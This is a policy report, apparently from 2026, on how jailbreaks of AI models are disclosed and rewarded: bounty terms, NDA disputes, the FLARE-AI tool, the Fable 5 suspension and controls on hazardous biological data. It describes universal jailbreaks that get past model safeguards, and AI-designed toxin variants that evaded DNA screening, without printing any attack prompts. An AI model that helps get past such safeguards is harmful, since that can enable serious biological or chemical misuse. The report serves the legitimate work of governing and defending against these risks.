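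In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researcher followed established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would not close the researcher's account for that work.

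The technical commitment is harder to keep because a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. The group suggested, among other things, letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for testers. That would help people with university posts more than people working alone.

Longpre's group was most concerned with who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved this decision for themselves. A company with that power can decide afterwards that a researcher who embarrassed it had bad motives, so its promise of safe harbor is weakest for the people most likely to need it. Anthropic's public bug bounty policy of May 2026 still offered safe harbor to people who acted in good faith "in our sole determination", but the company says it will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows a list of rules, such as not keeping data and not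 demanding payment for silence.

In 2025, 34 authors with backgrounds in machine learning, law, security and social science put forward a fuller scheme. Two of them summarised it: Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, asked companies to refrain from legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the rules of engagement. This would put the burden on the company. The scheme also included:

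- a standard report giving the system tested, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violated
- reporting programmes that accept safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security flaws, and let people report anonymously
- a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected and set a date for making it public.

For flaws in a model's answers, the standard report would also state how often the bad answer appears. Otherwise a developer that tried the prompt once and got a refusal could dismiss a real problem.

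HackerOne, which manages bug bounties for many companies, published standard safe harbor terms for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. It also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. Companies don't have to draft their own terms, and testers get the same wording from every company that adopts them.

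The HackerOne terms apply only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a tester examining a shop's customer-service chatbot might need promises from both the shop and the company that supplies the model. The terms are voluntary, cannot bind prosecutors, and do not make it legal to produce abuse images.

### British advice on reporting programmes

Legal protection is of limited use if nobody reads the reports. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) surveyed the policies of 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

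In September 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses: adapting vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, with advice for companies that wanted to improve how they handle vulnerability disclosure.

The advice distinguishes bounty programmes, which pay for reports of ways around a safeguard, from disclosure programmes, which accept them without paying. According to Professional Security, the advice drew partly on the institute's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest.

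Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles for disclosure programmes. A programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The company should look for weaknesses and deal with those it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to reproduce and to track, for example through unique IDs. The two agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

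The hardest questions remained open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how public a programme should be, and how companies should cooperate when one attack works on several models. AI companies have since answered these questions quite differently.

### What each company accepts

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was then beginning to test an invitation-only program that would pay for universal jailbreaks. The following year it ran another round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for safeguards it had not yet deployed.

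By 2026 the biological bounty was permanent. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement before receiving the questions. They also get free access to a version of the model for authorised testing, so they should not risk a ban for that work.

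In July OpenAI (2026) made a temporary bounty permanent as the Bio Bounty Program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It too requires an application and an NDA. Anthropic's newer cyber security programme works differently. It opened on HackerOne after a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe the programme's terms and compare them with those of the biological bounties. Rich Barton-Cooper is an experienced jailbreaker, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

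| Term | Anthropic's biological bounty | OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Anthropic's cyber programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Universal jailbreaks that answer set biological questions | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 |
| Entry | By application | By application | Open to anyone |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | NDA covers prompts, answers and findings | Allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
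| Telling other developers | No clear permission | No clear permission | Allowed |
| Grading | Private rubric | Private rubric | Review by Anthropic |
| Reward | Up to $35,000 | $50,000, or less for partial success | None |

In March 2026, OpenAI also launched a Safety Bug Bounty for a broader range of problems (OpenAI, 2026). It pays, for example, for ways to hijack another person's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as browsing on a user's behalf. The attack has to work at least half the time. General jailbreaks are out of scope, such as one that produces rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if it could take a specific step to fix them.

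This leaves out many harms that are more serious than rude language but less serious than biological weapons. For example, someone who finds a jailbreak that produces detailed advice on stalking would have to hope that OpenAI made an exception. Requiring a specific fix makes sense for a team that has to close each report, but it excludes weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, which may be the ones the public most needs to know about.

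Anthropic's public bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but gives an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons. This slightly overstates the problem in Anthropic's case, but the company promises no reward for emailed reports, and it is unclear whether its safe harbor covers research that its policy places out of scope.

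Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The programmes focus on ordinary security problems such as stolen data or access to other people's accounts. Google's programme does accept some attacks that use prompts. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that three of its four categories were in scope, but testers had to report harmful content elsewhere.

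Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives. Users can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but neither form lets them explain how a jailbreak works. Google does not acknowledge the feedback or promise to act on it. xAI asks people to email its safety team. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the team evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case doesn't establish how xAI treats reports in general, but xAI should have answered a report this serious.

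### The dispute over secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that a jailbreak published before a fix could help anyone who copies it. Anthropic's agreement also protects its question set and details of its classifiers that could help people evade them. Keeping a grading scheme private makes it harder to tailor answers to it.

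Google has a different objection to treating jailbreaks like software bugs. It argues that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so a disclosure programme is unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report supports their argument. Even if a full repair takes years, a company can warn its monitoring staff about a new attack the same day.

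Their strongest complaint is about secrecy after a jailbreak is fixed. Participants in Anthropic's bounty cannot discuss even a resolved jailbreak without consent, and the restriction has no end date. Under the coordinated disclosure customs of computer security, the finder could publish after a few months and tell other affected companies in the meantime. OpenAI's 2023 policy for infrastructure flaws was closer to this custom, since the company aimed to authorise publication within 90 days.

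Anthropic could answer that a repaired jailbreak may still be dangerous, because a small change might revive it or it might work on another company's model. That is a reason to withhold the prompts, but a weak reason to stop a researcher from saying, after a repair, that she found a universal jailbreak and that the company took three weeks to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would allow such a general account while keeping prompts and harmful answers secret. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers.

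The terms also let Anthropic store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely, while participants need its permission to publish their own work. As a result, outsiders learn about failed safeguards mainly when the company chooses to tell them. Contract reviewers can face similar limits. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, published only a summary of their pilot review at OpenAI, with the company's redactions.

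Anthropic is much more open about cyber security than about biology, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to pressure from the US government after the Fable 5 suspension. A better justification may be that a leaked biological jailbreak could do more lasting harm, since nobody can patch what it reveals. This would support a longer embargo for biology, but not a permanent one, because a company can block a jailbreak equally well in either field.

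They also suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record of a danger could help someone prove negligence later. They cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars and OpenAI's support, since withdrawn, for a 2026 bill limiting developers' liability. This evidence shows that companies worry about liability, but it doesn't show that this worry is why any particular report was ignored, since an overworked safety team would send the same automated reply.

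The two authors have an interest in the outcome, since people in their line of work would gain from better access and public credit. Some of their criticisms apply more to earlier programmes. For example, they ask for year-round channels, which both biological bounties now offer to accepted applicants. Still, their quotations from Anthropic's agreement match its published terms.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

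Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria now, in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and to let an independent specialist hear appeals. In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, the body that has coordinated software flaws since 1988. It would be independent of the developers and would do four things:

1. It would accept reports all year, after checking who the submitters were.
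2. It would grade them on a common scale, with help from outside specialists.
3. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix.
4. It would then help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers, and release figures on how common jailbreaks were and how long each model took to repair.

The common figures would be particularly useful to customers and regulators, who now must rely on each company's own account. Independent grading would also reduce the temptation to call a serious finding minor. Developers can already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information on how much they share.

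A clearinghouse would have its own risks. It would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so a single leak could expose every developer at once. It would depend on funding from the developers whose failures it graded. It could not force a company to repair anything, though publishing repair times would put some pressure on slow ones.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have built part of this system: FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting flaws in any AI system. Before designing it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and AI incident databases. They also consulted 49 people at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some were security researchers, who tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

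The 12 systems compared differed widely. Only three accepted anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, and one from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had 53. Most forms asked which model had the flaw but not for details developers need to reproduce it, such as the version or whether the user reached the model through a website or another product. Only two asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public or was about to.

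Eight of the systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when their models might have the same weakness. A researcher who wanted to warn all of them had to fill in many overlapping forms. Some researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports.

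FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the tool directs the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on such cases in its form.

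FLARE-AI then asks only the questions that fit the case. Six answers are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. The answers identify the affected system and classify the type of flaw and possible harm using published lists. FLARE-AI turns them into a file that other organisations' software can read. By default, the tool keeps no copy. The researcher can download the file and send it herself, or choose from the recipients the tool suggests.

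One of those recipients is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a report enters VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC staff and a specialist AI team at the same institute review it. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on those developers' models. They can also publish a notice and assign the flaw a CVE ID, a standard reference number that security teams use to track vulnerabilities.

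It is uncertain how well flaw reporting modeled on software security will work for jailbreaks. A CVE entry usually identifies the versions of a product that have a flaw and the version that fixes it. Developers can change a hosted chatbot without telling users, so a jailbreak may stop working overnight without anyone outside the company knowing why. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that existing disclosure systems have few precedents for many machine learning flaws.

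FLARE-AI also reaches few organisations so far. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called the public release a demonstration when they announced it on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The tool could prepare a report for dozens of recipients, but delivered it only to a few that had agreed to take part. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on the design, but this did not commit them to act on reports. The developers have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

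### One jailbreak, two routes

Suppose an independent researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets dangerous biological answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. She applies to Anthropic's bounty program, is accepted and signs the NDA. She runs the jailbreak on Anthropic's question set and submits it through HackerOne. Anthropic grades the answers, pays her $20,000 and trains a classifier to block the technique.

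The tester now needs Anthropic's consent to tell OpenAI or Google about the jailbreak. The published terms don't make clear whether this applies to something she knew before she joined, and she would be unwise to guess. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks people who find ordinary software flaws to send a separate report to each affected company, and promises never to restrict such reports. But that policy excludes adversarial testing of models. The jailbreak at least stays out of public view. Anthropic might warn the other developers itself, though she would have no way of knowing. If it doesn't, Claude's safeguards improve while the other two chatbots remain vulnerable.

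If she uses FLARE-AI instead, she answers no, yes and no to the opening questions, describes the jailbreak and names all three models. The tool suggests sending the report to the three developers and CERT/CC. While the system is a demonstration, some reports may not be delivered automatically, but CERT/CC can review her report and contact all three developers together. She has signed no agreement, so she can also email the developers herself and later publish a general description.

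This route warns more of the people who could respond, but each additional recipient could leak the report, as with Heartbleed. CERT/CC would also have to decide whether its usual 45-day deadline suits a jailbreak that one developer has blocked and another has not. The researcher would receive no payment, and nothing in FLARE-AI stops a developer from closing her account. If she applied for Anthropic's bounty afterwards, the company might already have her report from CERT/CC and decide the jailbreak was no longer new. A researcher who needs the money therefore has a reason to sign the NDA first.

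## 2025 to 2026: measured uplift in biology and controlled access to hazardous data

The secrecy of the biological bounties makes sense only if a chatbot's answers could help someone make a biological weapon. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied whether chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. By then, a Microsoft-led team was finishing a two-year effort to fix a biosecurity flaw before disclosing it publicly. In 2026, several groups proposed lasting controls on hazardous biological data and software.

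### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 people to have access to chatbots and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

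The participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team gave the goals but not the methods to participants, who had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the models' capabilities rather than the effectiveness of their safeguards.

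The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks, which the researchers call the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, but a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

Chatbots seemed to help most with growing cells. About 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the chatbot group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

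Too few people finished the core sequence for the main comparison to settle much. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to chatbots would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The model gives an 85.5% probability that chatbots help at least a little.

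The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence. That ratio would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to 8.7%, an uplift of about two percentage points. The top of the interval, 2.35, would mean an uplift of about nine points.

### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. They calculate that, because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is fair evidence against a very large effect on novices, but little evidence either way about a moderate one.

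The trial tested whether novices could carry out laboratory work, while most earlier tests had measured knowledge or written protocols. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had beaten expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the UK AI Security Institute had found that models helped novices write protocols. Carrying out a protocol also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice these errors.

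Participants also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have solved this.

These figures are hard to apply to a real attacker. The team supplied an equipped laboratory and kept the tasks separate, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and join the steps together. But an attacker might also have more training, more time or a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

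There is less evidence on newer models. The technology site Stuff reports that two recent studies of novices reached different conclusions. In one, by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, access to models enabled people with limited biology experience to complete biosecurity tasks. The participants worked on computers, where a model can do more of the work itself.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for its more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and it concerns people with far more money and expertise than the novices in the trial. No comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model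 seems to be public.

### How the team kept its own trial safe

A trial that lets novices practise making viruses could create the danger it measures. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by using harmless materials and making sure the tasks were not dangerous in combination. The human cells had tested negative for pathogens, and the bacteria were a standard harmless laboratory strain. The virus does not cause disease, and it carried only a gene for a glowing protein. The RNA in the last task was unrelated to the virus.

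These substitutions reduce realism somewhat, but they let the team observe the relevant skills without anyone handling a dangerous pathogen. The same approach would not work for testing whether a model can explain how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, because evaluators would have to ask about that pathogen.

An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the study's design, considered the risks of publishing the results and approved their publication. The team therefore had outside review both before the work began and before the paper came out, which independent jailbreak researchers rarely have. The board was not wholly independent, since two of the funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, to which the chatbots' makers belong, each had a representative on it.

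The researchers made their registration documents, statistical plan and analysis code public. Their list of public materials does not include the participants' conversations with the chatbots, which would contain weeks of laboratory advice from models without classifiers. Readers can therefore check the calculations but not how often the models gave bad advice.

### A gap in DNA screening

Someone who designs a dangerous protein on a computer still needs DNA to make it. Specialist companies make DNA to order, and many use software that compares each order with known hazards. This makes DNA synthesis a good place to stop an attack, provided the software detects the hazard.

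In October 2023, researchers preparing for a workshop at the University of Washington found that synthesis companies' screening often missed toxin sequences altered with AI. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had used AI to produce altered versions of the toxin ricin with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the university's David Baker. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), reports that they sent the sequences to four companies and virtually all passed the screening. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised the researchers against distributing their paper.

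The team took his advice. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, it deliberately followed the example of computer security. For ten months it worked in confidence with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to study the weakness and improve the screening software. It delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the patches. The paper appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025, about two years after the discovery.

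Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, report that the patches greatly improved detection. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the patched tools flagged an average of 97% of the altered sequences most likely to work like the original proteins. Before the patches, some of the tools could not detect such sequences reliably.

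The remaining 3% is a small share, but it is an average. Some tools may perform worse, and an attacker would look for the weakest one. The researchers also used computer predictions to decide which altered proteins were likely to work, so the study demonstrated a gap in screening but not that anyone could use it to obtain a working toxin. The gap was still worth repairing, because the repair took much less work than finding out whether someone could.

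Screening software was well suited to coordinated disclosure because a small number of organisations maintain it and can improve it for all their customers at once. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from the synthesis companies Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and from developers of screening software such as Aclid, Battelle and RTX BBN. The people who could fix the flaw therefore took part in the research and did not have to wait for a report. The drawback is that some of them also measured how well their own repairs worked.

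Patches to screening software don't help at companies that don't screen orders, and attackers may find other ways to disguise a sequence. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered it harder to predict hazardous proteins that do not exist yet. Software that compares sequences with known toxins may miss a new toxic protein that resembles none of them.

### How a scientist requests the withheld data

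Even with the patches, the team had to decide what to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others feared that the methods would help attackers. The team published the paper but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that now controls access to them.

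Suppose a developer of screening software wants to test a new product against the altered sequences. As Microsoft describes the procedure, she would go through these steps:

1. She applies to IBBIS and states her identity, her affiliation and how she intends to use the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, to make sure that only legitimate scientists doing relevant research get access.
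3. The committee considers which material she needs. IBBIS holds the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
4. If the committee approves, she signs a usage agreement suited to the case, which includes a promise not to disclose the material.
5. IBBIS then gives her the data.

The restrictions can end when the risk has fallen, though Microsoft's description gives no date or test for this. If IBBIS closes, a trusted successor is to take over the material. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material indefinitely.

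The IBBIS arrangement avoids several problems that kept US officials from sharing the details of the bird flu papers with only selected people in 2012. A private organisation holds the material, so officials do not have to worry about releasing it under freedom-of-information law. Fewer people need it, mainly those who develop or test screening software, and no country can claim it in return for supplying virus samples. *Science*, which had received one of the bird flu papers, accepted the plan. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

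The IBBIS arrangement also improves on the options Urbina and Ekins had for their list of toxic molecules, because they had no committee to judge requests and no institution to look after the file. But an applicant to IBBIS still depends on the committee's judgement, and Microsoft doesn't mention a deadline for decisions or a way to appeal them.

Microsoft's description appeared four days after the paper and does not include the number of requests made or granted. Those figures would help readers judge whether the committee was in practice keeping the data secret by rejecting almost everyone, or adding little protection by approving almost everyone.

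### Five levels for pathogen data

The IBBIS arrangement covers a single study. In the *Science* article *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue for similar controls on a whole class of data that could train AI models to design dangerous pathogens. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) set out the details in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

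The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, which do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels despite the similar name. The descriptions below simplify the categories, which are preliminary.

| Level | Data | Access | Main technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Logs of use and stated intent; limits on downloads |
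| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics infect new species, survive outside a host or escape diagnosis | Accredited identity | Physical security keys; hidden marks to trace leaks |
| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use | Secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on virus variants with greater ability to spread, cause disease or evade immunity, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand | Secure research environment with stricter checks, such as facial recognition |

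A secure research environment lets scientists work with data they can't download. They send their analysis program to the data, and a reviewer checks the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop scientists from removing the parameters of any model they trained there.

An independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would write the rules. Unlike US dual-use research policy, the rules would cover private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. If Congress did not create the board quickly, funding agencies such as NIH could write a first version of the rules.

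If a laboratory planned to measure how well variants of a flu virus escape human antibodies, the lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the board. A committee at the institution or in the region would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. If the scientist thought the level was too high, she could appeal to an independent body.

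Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little to individual judgement. They criticise US policy for asking scientists what they can "reasonably" anticipate, but their own definitions use almost the same wording for what a model might learn from data. They recognise the problem and want the board to replace these definitions with exact lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two committees could easily classify the same experiment differently.

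### Does withholding data limit a model?

The levels are useful only if leaving data out of training limits a model's abilities in that area. Developers excluded certain viral data from the training of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, and Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences. Both models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses.

Some of Bloomfield's co-authors also trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting other such sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This supports the claim that data matter, but also shows that other people can partly undo the effect of excluding data from an open-weight model's training.

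Bloomfield and colleagues are less certain about which data matter most. They assume that measurements of what a virus does are particularly dangerous, because its genetic sequence alone does not show how well it spreads. But they acknowledge that some models predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. If future models could infer enough from sequences, restricting data at levels 3 and 4 would achieve much less, and the classification would need revision.

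Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more cautiously, saying that researchers connected with a conference marking Asilomar's 50th anniversary supported controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Supporting that goal does not commit each signatory to the framework's five levels.

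### Controlled access to biological AI tools

Controls can also apply to software trained on these data. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. It gives the example of tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how easily it spreads. These predictions help vaccine developers, but someone could also use them to design a more dangerous variant.

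*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, credits the framework to Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello and describes it as a complement to the data levels. Access depends on how risky a tool is, so most tools can stay open. For the rest, the provider checks that users are legitimate. NTI argues that this discourages misuse and allows oversight of how people use a tool after they get access.

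*Know Your Scientist* (2026) explains why a provider needs both identity checks and monitoring. The proposal adapts banks' checks against money laundering. The first of its three tiers verifies a researcher's identity through an institution that already employs, trains and supervises her. The other two screen the tool's output and look for suspicious patterns of use, which could reveal that a trusted scientist had gradually begun to misuse the tool. The identity check is still needed because monitoring alone might detect misuse without revealing who was responsible.

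Biohub, a biomedical research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, already restricts certain keywords and sequences on its platform of biological models. According to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, scientists who need them must fill in a short form, and approval may take up to 30 days. That wait would hardly matter in a three-year project but could rule out a quick test of somebody else's result.

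Such systems are still rare. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had safeguards in 2025. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 13 tools as high-risk and in need of immediate action. Eight of those were open-source, so an access check on them could cover only future versions.

### Burden, fairness and data that are already public

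Scientists have practical reasons to worry about slower research. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that applicants have found some decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal, so they propose deadlines and appeals. *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with their co-author Jassi Pannu, includes an estimate that the rules would restrict only about 1% of biological data.

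That 1% would mainly affect people who study dangerous viruses, including those developing vaccines and treatments. The upper levels also depend on technology that is expensive or unproven. Bloomfield and colleagues say that keeping data hidden securely while scientists work with it may be impossible, and that identifying users by how they type would take months of monitoring. They want Congress to pay for shared secure environments so that small laboratories can comply. Without that money, the burden on researchers would be much harder to justify.

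Delays in data access would do the most damage during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), another commentary from the University of Virginia, examines how the data levels would have worked in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak, but it is hard to decide when an outbreak qualifies. Scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genome on January 11, 2020, but the World Health Organization did not declare an international emergency until January 30, so an exemption that depended on the declaration would have come nearly three weeks late. Lifting the restrictions automatically for a newly discovered human virus would avoid this delay, but some data would be released before anyone knew how dangerous they were.

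Access checks also favour people with recognised employers. *Know Your Scientist* relies on universities and other institutions because they already vet their staff, which makes the system cheaper but leaves independent researchers without an obvious sponsor. Scientists in poorer countries might also have to ask foreign committees for data about viruses circulating at home if most approved institutions and secure computers were elsewhere.

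Controlled access can sometimes give people data they couldn't get before. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that US biological data are scattered among incompatible systems, and proposes a managed framework partly to make them easier to use. A fair application process would help a scientist who can't get a dataset at all, but would only slow down someone who can already download it freely. This argument for controlled access is therefore stronger for closed government data than for sequences in public databases.

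The most basic objection is that much of the hazardous data is already public. Nobody can withdraw it, as Axios points out, so Bloomfield and colleagues limit their rules to new data. They argue that biological measurements are expensive and require expertise, while AI software is becoming easier to obtain, so controlling the data may be more effective than controlling the software. This argument is persuasive for large experiments that nobody has yet done, such as measuring the effects of thousands of mutations in a pandemic virus, but weak for ordinary viral genomes, because public databases already hold so many. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, since a single laboratory abroad could publish the same measurements.

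## June 2026: a jailbreak report takes a model offline

In June 2026, US officials took about a day to decide that a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 model justified restricting it, whereas the committees that control biological data may take weeks over a single request. Anthropic then withdrew the model for all users. The officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so they argued about it while the model was offline. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for future cases.

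### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's most capable models to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

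- June 11: Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.
- June 12: Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave it 90 minutes. A Commerce Department order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.
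- June 14: Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks, which ended without agreement by June 16.
- June 26: The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- June 30: The government lifted the controls on both models.
- July 1: Fable 5 returned with a new safeguard classifier.

Accounts of June 12 differ slightly. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts the 90-minute deadline after the written order, while Axios and Fortune put it before.

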